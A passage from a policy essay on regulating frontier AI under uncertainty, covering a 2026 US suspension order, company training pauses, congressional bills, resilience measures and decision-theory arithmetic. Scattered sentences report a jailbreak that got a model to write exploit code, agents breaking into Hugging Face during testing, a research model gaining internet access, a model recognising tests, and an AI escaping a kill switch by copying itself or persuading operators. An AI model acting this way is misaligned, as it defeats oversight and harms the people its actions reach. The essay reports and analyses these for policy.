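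Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order came after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. On that evidence, the jailbreak added almost no risk, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. It still trained the new classifier, which also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

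The order was precautionary in one respect, because the models stayed off until Anthropic had satisfied officials. But officials had published no standard for the company to meet. Anthropic argued that every safeguard has some narrow jailbreak, so if one were enough to recall a model, developers could release no new models. Sunstein's objection applies in practice here, because a demand for perfect safety would rule out every product.

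The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using its power over emerging technologies for the first time, according to an expert Reuters consulted. Other experts said the rules do not cover remote access, which is how most customers use these models.

Critics of the order mostly accepted the government's power to block a model but objected to the procedure. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also accepted blocking in "extraordinary situations" but warned of "impulse and political favoritism", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. His suspicion had some basis, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic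 surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Secretary had then designated it a supply-chain risk. That does not prove that the June order was a reprisal, but without published criteria it would be hard for either Anthropic or officials to show whether it was.

The order also affected other developers. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

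### Companies that paused

OpenAI has paused some of its own work at least twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also introduces safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI has therefore adopted a version of the precautionary procedure, but it judges its own safety cases.

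Anthropic's training delay is longer, at least six weeks, and is meant to give the company time to better protect its next model against theft and improve that model's alignment. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, so outsiders can't check the delay. But Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in its securities filing of 26 October. Even Tech Trenches concludes that the company probably postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

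The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals have not stopped. The group has its own preferred policy, a temporary joint pause by the United States and China, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of making the model harder to steal, which Anthropic could gain even if the delay did not postpone dangerous capabilities.

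Mowshowitz criticizes the reasoning behind the delay. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can, or of how he would discover that he was wrong, and asks for a much better safety case. A precautionary regulator would have to ask for one too.

### What the legal proposals would require

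Senator Adam Schiff of California said in October that profit and competition make voluntary restraint hard to sustain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had made a similar argument in a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

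By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to impose such limits, and a group of nonprofits had gone to court. None of the bills had become law.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against outsiders | Discussion draft |
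| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency review of the most powerful models before release | Introduced in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September |
| Public Citizen and others' lawsuit | A court order against further development of the most advanced models | Filed on 12 November |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug regulation, because a developer could not release a model without approval. It would do less about dangers that arise before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them internally, so a rule about release would not have applied to them.

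The SAFE AI Act would regulate development more closely. Evaluators inside a company could see models that are never released to the public, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A deadline protects companies from endless delay, but the developer bears the burden of proof only if it must keep waiting when the reviewers are still unsure on the last day. Otherwise, the burden is on the government.

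A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence, whatever safety case a developer made. Companies would also have to suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety requirements. The government could break up companies that disobeyed and imprison their executives for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Regulators would have to decide when a system exceeds the human brain in most functions, which is difficult when models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

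The lawsuit names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX, and relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the lawsuit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The nonprofits want a precautionary result, but in civil court the burden of proof normally lies with the side that sues.

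Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

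California may therefore act first. The state's recommendations include a cap on the computing power a company may devote to having AI do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Regulators could limit this activity without first proving that any particular model is dangerous.

### Lost benefits, foreign rivals and concentrated power

Opponents of precaution point first to the benefits people would lose. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that advances in AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour, so nobody should slow them lightly. They also want the government to prepare the option of slowing down, through measures that would do little harm if the risks prove overblown. Rodriguez replies that companies could stop building more powerful models while people keep using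 existing ones, which are nowhere near fully exploited. This would reduce the loss but not remove it, since some discoveries may need a model that does not yet exist.

A national rule could also let foreign developers take the lead. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

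A rule's effect on that lead depends on what it delays. If regulators take 60 days to review each release and developers work on the next model meanwhile, every American model reaches the public 60 days late, but the delay does not grow. Amodei's proposed wait before developers may use a new model to help build its successors can slow each generation in turn. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, four generations would use up 360 days, about all of a 12-month lead. The loss would be smaller if researchers could do useful work without the newest model, or if American export controls slowed Chinese developers, as Amodei hopes.

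Others fear the officials who would have the power to block AI systems. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers who cannot afford the lawyers. Sanders has a similar worry but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he thinks a handful of companies already have far too much power.

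The June order lends some support to Le Pogam's first complaint, because it was against a company already in dispute with the administration. A licensing law could limit such abuse by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Writing the criteria would be the hardest part, because nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough to show that the most capable models are safe.

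## The case for resilience: social and technical defences together

Some defences are worth building even if nobody can show whether the most capable models are safe. If criminals use ransomware to lock a hospital's records and demand payment, the hospital can recover the records from offline copies, whether or not the criminals used AI. Supporters of resilience want governments to put more effort into such defences because they help under many different forecasts.

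Three researchers wrote the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026) with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the guide advises governments to do more than predict how likely and how severe a harm will be. Governments can also make society less vulnerable, limit how far harm spreads, and stay able to adapt as they learn more. A hospital could do this by patching its software, keeping its departments' networks separate, and changing its procedures after each incident.

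Officials in other fields have long had to plan without reliable forecasts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the "monitor-and-adapt" method, which has shaped American defence planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood control. Dutch planners can strengthen the dikes for the next few decades, keep measuring the sea, and leave room to build more, all without knowing how far the sea will rise by 2100. Ranking risks by likelihood can miss new ones. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead.

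Probabilities still matter when a defence is expensive. Suppose a disease-surveillance network costs $1 billion over ten years, prevents $800 million of losses from natural outbreaks, and would save another $20 billion if someone used AI to start a pandemic. The network is worth building if the chance of such an attack over the decade is above 1%, because 1% of $20 billion covers the remaining $200 million of the cost. If there were no natural outbreaks, the chance would have to be above 5%. If the network prevented more than $1 billion of losses from natural outbreaks, it would be worth building even if the chance of an AI-assisted attack were zero.

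### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps that lead to harm from AI. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Developers and governments can act on the first two steps by training a model to refuse requests or limiting who may use it. Adaptation means taking the capability and its spread as given and acting on the later steps.

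Suppose a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign state. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping its employees' contact details private (avoidance). It can make the attempt less likely to succeed by training its staff and by letting only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't tell which designs to trust (remedy).

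Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to elections. A government can outlaw interference, warn voters about fake recordings, and in extreme cases hold the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. Bernardi and colleagues give these measures as examples and do not claim that any of them works well.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying and assessing risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and measuring the results to find out what works. They expect resilience to matter more as AI becomes cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A law covering every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to more developers each year, including smaller ones, and perhaps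 eventually to private individuals.

Restrictions on models also hinder good uses. A model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a medical student. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement such restrictions, much as countries build flood defences while cutting emissions. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

### AI as a normal technology

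Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, base their case for resilience on a broader view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without treating it as a coming superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because the model often lacks information about how its answers will be used. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal. Email filters and browsers are better placed to detect misuse, since they can check where a link leads. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose training models to refuse, which they think can deter casual criminals, but they expect determined ones to get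 round it.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people who disagree about AI's future should be able to support many of the same policies. These include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early warning systems, and requiring companies to report incidents. Encouraging open-weight releases is more divisive. It gives more defenders access to powerful AI, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would cautiously encourage such releases for now and change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But a government that changed course could restrict only future models, not those already released.

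Some people who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI accept much of their policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to think that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs, but says their policy conclusions may still be correct, because defenders have even more need to keep up if AI is unusually dangerous. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, note that experts disagree strongly about AI's future and propose resilience as the central goal of AI policy (RAND, 2026). They contrast resilience with the wait-and-see approach to AI and with the earlier failure to act on social media.

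The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers emerge unpredictably, even for its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling some products. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond that such restrictions would delay the wide availability of similar abilities by at most a few months. They accept that delaying a release to test the model could give defenders more time to prepare.

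### Two threats, layer by layer

Developers already combine several technical safeguards against biological attacks and cyberattacks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) covers five: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring use, controlling access, and testing models before release. Other people and organisations provide the defences outside the model.

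| Layer | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Filter dangerous biology out of the training data and train the model to refuse | Train the model to refuse requests for attacks | Developers |
| Access controls | Give fuller help only to vetted researchers | Give the strongest hacking abilities only to vetted defenders | Developers |
| Checks outside the model | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Repair flaws and install the repairs | Suppliers, software makers and their customers |
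| Detection | Look for unusual outbreaks | Look for intruders | Health agencies for outbreaks, each organisation for its own network |
| Response | Isolate cases, treat patients and develop vaccines | Disconnect infected machines and restore files from backups | Mostly taxpayers for outbreaks, each organisation for its own network |

Someone with little training who wants to start an outbreak might ask a chatbot for help. If the developer has filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, the model can offer less. Experiments support this safeguard, though it makes the model less useful to scientists. The developer can partly make up for this by offering a version with more knowledge of biology to researchers whose identity it has checked. If that version leaks, however, both the filtering and the identity checks fail.

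The attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. Screening works against people who use an open-weight model or no AI at all. But an attacker turned away by one supplier can try another, so nearly all suppliers have to take part. A supplier that screens when its rivals don't has to pay for the checks and may lose customers to them, which is a reason for governments to make screening compulsory.

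Covid-19 gives some idea of how well detection and response work. Regulators authorised the first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, much faster than for any earlier vaccine. By then, about 1.5 million people had died. A pathogen designed to spread quickly could leave even less time to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have an advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it.

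Suppose a gang wants to break into a hospital's network. Refusals are less useful here, because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from the person who has to repair it. Controlling access can work better. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos 5 only to a few defenders.

The value of such a head start depends on how defenders use it. Suppose they have three months before attackers get a similar model. If organisations repair half of their remaining vulnerable systems each month, 12.5% are still exposed after three months. If they repair only a tenth each month, about 73% are. The same restriction by the developer therefore protects far more people when organisations such as hospitals can afford technicians to make the repairs.

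A software patch protects a computer only once it is installed. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to disrupt at least a third of England's hospital trusts. If an attacker gets in, a hospital can still limit the damage by separating its networks, so that an infection in one department does not spread to the rest, and by restoring its files from offline backups.

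Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in the history of cybersecurity. For years, software that anyone could download has searched for flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited because they could examine their own systems more deeply than outsiders could. But they acknowledge that the early years of internet attacks were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI may upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at particular risk.

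Defenders have begun to use AI in the same way. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting an unknown software flaw in 2025. They nevertheless find little concrete evidence of how well resilience measures work against AI-related threats. Most of their examples, including backups and separate networks, come from experience with older dangers. That experience is relevant, since a backup restores files however the attacker got in, but it does not show how well the measures would cope with many more attacks at once.

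### The arithmetic of defence in depth

Engineers call an arrangement of several layers, in which one can hold when another fails, defence in depth. Suppose that three layers fail to stop an attack 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6% of the time.

Three rather unreliable layers can therefore do better than a single layer that stops 99% of attacks.

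But layers of defence often share weaknesses. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's connection to the power grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. An engineer who had multiplied the chance of losing the grid by the chance of losing the generators would have badly underestimated the risk of losing both.

Suppose that a shared cause defeats all three layers 5% of the time, and that they fail independently the rest of the time. The chance that an attack gets through is then

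0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0557, or about 5.6%.

If one AI model filtered users' requests, screened DNA orders and watched for intruders, a single jailbreak might defeat all three defences. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument against letting only a few companies build powerful models. If many applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as computer worms exploited the widespread use of Windows in the 2000s.

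The calculation also helps show which improvements are worth making. Cutting the failure rate of one layer from 10% to 5% would reduce the total only from 5.6% to 5.3%. Halving the probability of the shared cause instead would reduce it to 3.1%. Adding a fourth layer that failed 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would instead reduce it to 1.7%.

Technical and social measures are worth combining because they often fail for different reasons. If a jailbreak gets past a model's filter, a hospital still has its offline backups, and a budget cut that closes a public health laboratory does not weaken the filter. Some events, such as a war or a long power cut, could still cause both kinds of measure to fail.

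If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, an attacker who can keep trying will get through about once in 167 attempts on average. Defenders therefore need to notice failed attempts and stop the attacker before the next one, a need the simple multiplication leaves out.

These failure rates are invented, and outsiders can rarely estimate the real ones. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly reported some measure against AI risks, but that companies rarely named the risk each measure was meant to address. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company has three layers of defence against one risk or one layer against each of three. The voluntary reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, an international initiative, includes no question about this, even after its May 2026 revision.

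### What people propose and who pays

Most proposed safeguards concern AI systems and the organisations that build or use them. By November 2026, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had catalogued 2,206 proposed safeguards, and only a small share concerned societal resilience.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* describes an earlier version of the catalogue, which contained 831 proposals from 13 frameworks. It sorted them into four groups: governance and oversight, technical security, operating procedures, and transparency. These groups had 23 subcategories, on topics such as risk committees, model training and audits. Only the subcategory on incident response gave the protection of critical infrastructure as an example.

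The number of proposals does not show how much anyone spends on a safeguard or how well it works. A catalogue of AI frameworks may leave out useful defences that people know by other names, such as hospital backups, which long predate concern about advanced AI. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) also criticises the earlier version for relying entirely on published proposals. It examines how organisations responded to real AI incidents and adds new categories to the catalogue's scheme.

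Funding for resilience is also small compared with spending on AI. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for computing infrastructure over four years, which is equivalent to £4 million about every 20 minutes. This gap does not prove that resilience needs more money, since a backup costs far less than a data centre. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has also pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, though it is unclear how much will go to resilience.

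Resilience is still likely to receive too little investment. When a hospital secures its network, it also protects other organisations that an intruder might have reached through it, but those organisations do not help pay for it. Developers also bear only part of the losses when someone misuses their models. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but taxpayers who have to pay for defences against those companies' products may see this as a defect.

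Governments could shift some of the cost. Bengio and colleagues discuss tax credits for companies that build defences, advance commitments to buy new defences, and liability rules that would make developers pay for more of the harm their AI causes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. A similar tax could pay for hospital security, but this would give up the advantage of imposing no costs on the companies.

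Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should want to pay for resilience out of self-interest. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are a normal part of complex technological systems. If AI accidents keep happening, a country that copes with them well could gain more from AI than one that built the best models first. Resilience also partly answers the worry that caution helps foreign rivals, since a country can prepare for accidents without slowing its developers down.

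### Can society adapt fast enough?

Resilience takes time to build, and capable models may spread before it is in place. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after they understood its dangers well. Technicians can install a software patch in an afternoon, but replacing a hospital's old computers may take years. Resilience also requires many people to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not good at passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies, and suspect that this is why giving orders to a few AI companies seems so tempting.

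A weakness in one system can also disrupt others that are well prepared. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from reaching work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent backups may have to send patients away if its electricity supplier has none.

Supporters reply that a slow start is a reason to begin now. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release models in stages to give society more time. Even a short delay can help if defenders already have money and a plan, but does little if they start planning only when the model appears.

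Practical measures may reduce AI risks a great deal and still leave some large ones in place. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. On current trends, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing one, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). With reasonable, cost-effective measures, that number fell to five. These figures are judgements, with the same weaknesses as the extinction forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, and the measures included more than resilience.

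### Gradual social change

Resilience to an attack or accident is easier to plan than resilience to a slow change. After a ransomware attack, a hospital knows what it wants to restore. If AI gradually replaces much of the work in an occupation, or makes people trust the news less, there may be no earlier state to return to, and people may disagree about whether the change is harmful. The cause is also harder to establish. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI often contributes to harm much less directly than cigarettes do.

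Governments can prepare people for changes they cannot predict. Bengio and colleagues mention unemployment insurance, retraining, and monitoring which jobs are at risk. Unemployment insurance pays out regardless of why someone lost their job, so legislators do not have to decide whether AI was the cause. The International Monetary Fund has considered one scenario in which AI spreads slowly and unevenly, and another in which it spreads fast enough to require large economic adjustments early. Its deputy managing director, Bo Li, urged governments not to "lock your policy into one view", according to NewsGhana's *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook*.

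Measures that help people live with a change leave open whether it should happen. A town may support its unemployed journalists, for example, and still lose its newspaper. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to protect institutions like the press directly, which requires political choices that building a backup system does not.

### Loss of control

Critics have most reason to doubt resilience when the danger is an AI system that escapes human control. Unlike a storm, a capable AI system might search for a way round every layer of defence at once. The better it became at this, the less anyone could rely on the layers failing independently.

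Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stronger cybersecurity and infrastructure would also protect society from an AI system that acts against its users' wishes. They add that a system with dangerous tendencies would normally show them in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The first argument fits the incidents of 2026, most of which stemmed from flaws that known security practices can fix. The second argument is less convincing for a model that can often recognise a test, as OpenAI's Astra could.

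*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) attributes the lack of work on responding to loss-of-control incidents to a belief that nobody could manage them. It proposes two kinds of preparation, one of which is to preserve the physical and institutional means of containing an AI system, however capable it becomes. For instance, an operator might keep a power switch in its data centre that no software can override. The switch would not help if the system had copied itself elsewhere or persuaded the people in charge not to use it.

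Another defence is to prepare society for the damage that containment would do. Officials might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure in an emergency, and they will hesitate if hospitals, banks and food suppliers cannot work without it. Backup systems that do not depend on AI would make that decision easier, and would also be useful in an ordinary power cut. Governments may already have plans for losing critical infrastructure across a whole country, but the public cannot tell how well they would work.

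## What waiting costs and what acting early costs

A hospital that prepares to work without AI pays for the preparation even if the emergency never comes. Every early measure has this drawback, but waiting may lead to greater losses later. Which is worse depends on a few quantities. An invented example helps show where the five answers to the evidence dilemma differ on these quantities.

### One risk and five answers

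Suppose a new kind of AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and would do harm worth 1,000 if so. A safeguard costs 40 and prevents 80% of the harm if the government adopts it now.

If the government never acts, the expected cost is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If it acts now, it pays 40 for certain and still has a 10% chance of suffering the remaining 200, so the expected cost is 40 + 0.1 × 200 = 60. It could also wait until it knows whether the model is dangerous and pay for the safeguard only if it is. The expected cost of waiting depends on how well late action works and how good the evidence is.

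| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.1 × 1,000 | 100 |
| Act now | 40 + 0.1 × 200 | 60 |
| Wait for perfect evidence, late action prevents 80% | 0.1 × (40 + 200) | 24 |
| Wait for perfect evidence, late action prevents 30% | 0.1 × (40 + 700) | 74 |
| Wait, late action prevents 80%, evidence misses half of real dangers | 0.1 × (0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 1,000) | 62 |
| The same, but spend 5 on disclosure that cuts misses to 10% | 5 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 240 + 0.1 × 1,000) | 36.6 |

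These figures assume that no harm occurs during the wait, that the evidence never raises a false alarm, and that the government cannot recover any of the 40. They also assume that the government cares only about the average cost.

If false alarms flagged a quarter of harmless models as dangerous, the government would incur a cost of 40 unnecessarily in 22.5% of cases, adding 9 to the cost of each waiting policy. Disclosure would still cost less than acting now (45.6 versus 60). Harm during the wait has the same effect as a weaker late safeguard. With perfect evidence, waiting costs less than acting now as long as late action prevents more than 44% of the harm.

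People who would wait for strong evidence doubt the 10% figure and think the safeguard would cost more than 40, because that estimate leaves out products that nobody will build under the rule. If the safeguard cost 80, acting now would be no better than never acting. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with the dangers that evidence misses. In the example, disclosure lowers the cost of waiting by 25.4, net of its own cost.

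If-then commitments are meant to make late action more effective. If a developer prepares a safeguard before needing it, late action might prevent 80% of the harm instead of 30%. The best available choice would then cost 24 instead of 60, so the preparation would be worth up to 36. Advocates of precaution expect late action to work badly and the evidence to be poor. If late action prevents only 30% of the harm and the evidence misses half of real dangers, waiting costs 87, not much better than never acting.

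Supporters of resilience propose reducing the harm of 1,000 itself. Suppose better defences halve it and late action prevents only 30% of what remains. Acting now then costs 50 and waiting costs 39, so the defences make it reasonable to wait. They are worth up to 21, not counting any protection they provide against other threats.

### Choosing without a probability

The 10% is the hardest of these numbers to defend, but the government may not need to know it exactly. Take the case in which late action prevents only 30% of the harm, and let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Acting now costs 40 + 200*p* and waiting costs 740*p*, so acting now is better when

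40 + 200*p* < 740*p*, or *p* > 40/540, which is about 7.4%.

Someone who puts the danger at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore support the same policy. The calculation doesn't help when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for making decisions without probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the choice that would have been best in hindsight. Savage's rule, called minimax regret, is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

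| Choice | Regret if the model is dangerous | Regret if it is harmless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 740 − 240 = 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Never act | 1,000 − 240 = 760 | 0 | 760 |

Minimax regret, a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities, favours acting now. So someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the probabilities are worthless does not have to conclude that the government should hold back.

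However, the rule has a serious flaw because it ignores the probability of danger even when people have a good idea of it. If the chance of danger were one in a thousand, the expected cost would be 40.2 for acting now and 0.74 for waiting, yet minimax regret would still favour acting. The rule therefore also needs something like Gardiner's condition that the threat be realistic. If late action still prevents 80% of the harm, though, waiting for perfect evidence never causes regret, so the rule recommends waiting.

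### Why option value cuts both ways

Waiting is valuable in the example because the government can learn something before it chooses. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed this idea in 1974, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*. They were interested in irreversible decisions, such as whether to clear a forest.

In the OECD's example, an owner can clear a forest now, commit to keeping it forever, or wait and decide later. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case, while keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable and 60 if it doesn't. If these outcomes are equally likely, committing now to keep the forest is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one. The owner should therefore clear the forest now only if that is worth more than 230.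 An analyst who ignored the option to wait would set the threshold at 190.

The value of waiting depends on how the owner learns. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If the owner could discover the forest's value only by clearing part of it, they would learn nothing by waiting.

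Publishing a model's weights, like clearing a forest, is hard to undo, so option value seems to favour caution. But a rule can also commit money that can't be recovered, such as what companies spend on auditors or lose by abandoning a product. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, writes that the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis overrates a policy when it ignores the policy's sunk costs, and underrates it when it ignores the permanent damage the policy would prevent.

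Sunk costs can make a large difference. In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can pay once to end a pollutant's emissions, and the harm per unit of pollution changes at random. The government should act only when that harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend acting. If the harm has no upward or downward trend, γ is the positive solution of

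½σ²γ(γ − 1) = *r*,

where *r* is the interest rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates. With an interest rate of 4% and yearly fluctuations of 20%, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as high as usual before the government acts.

This is a good argument for patience when harm grows smoothly and officials can watch it approach the threshold, but it is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, which could do most of its harm before officials saw a trend.

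Option value may also matter less than basic estimates of benefit and harm. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but had a much smaller effect than ordinary factors such as the forests' value to people in other countries. Similarly, a government that has badly misjudged the harm from AI will gain little from calculating option value precisely.

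### What economists conclude for AI

Economists who have applied these ideas to AI disagree about whether to speed up or slow down. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a technology like generative AI gradually. In their model, industries can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster occurs, some of the industries that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so adoption should begin slowly and speed up later.

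Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the industries using the technology could not switch back to the old one, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

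A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities, while a short delay matters little when most of the gains lie far in the future. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, it should instead spread faster.

The delay is also long because people learn slowly in this example. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance that one is coming from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. Someone who expected any disaster to come within two or three years would get quite different dates.

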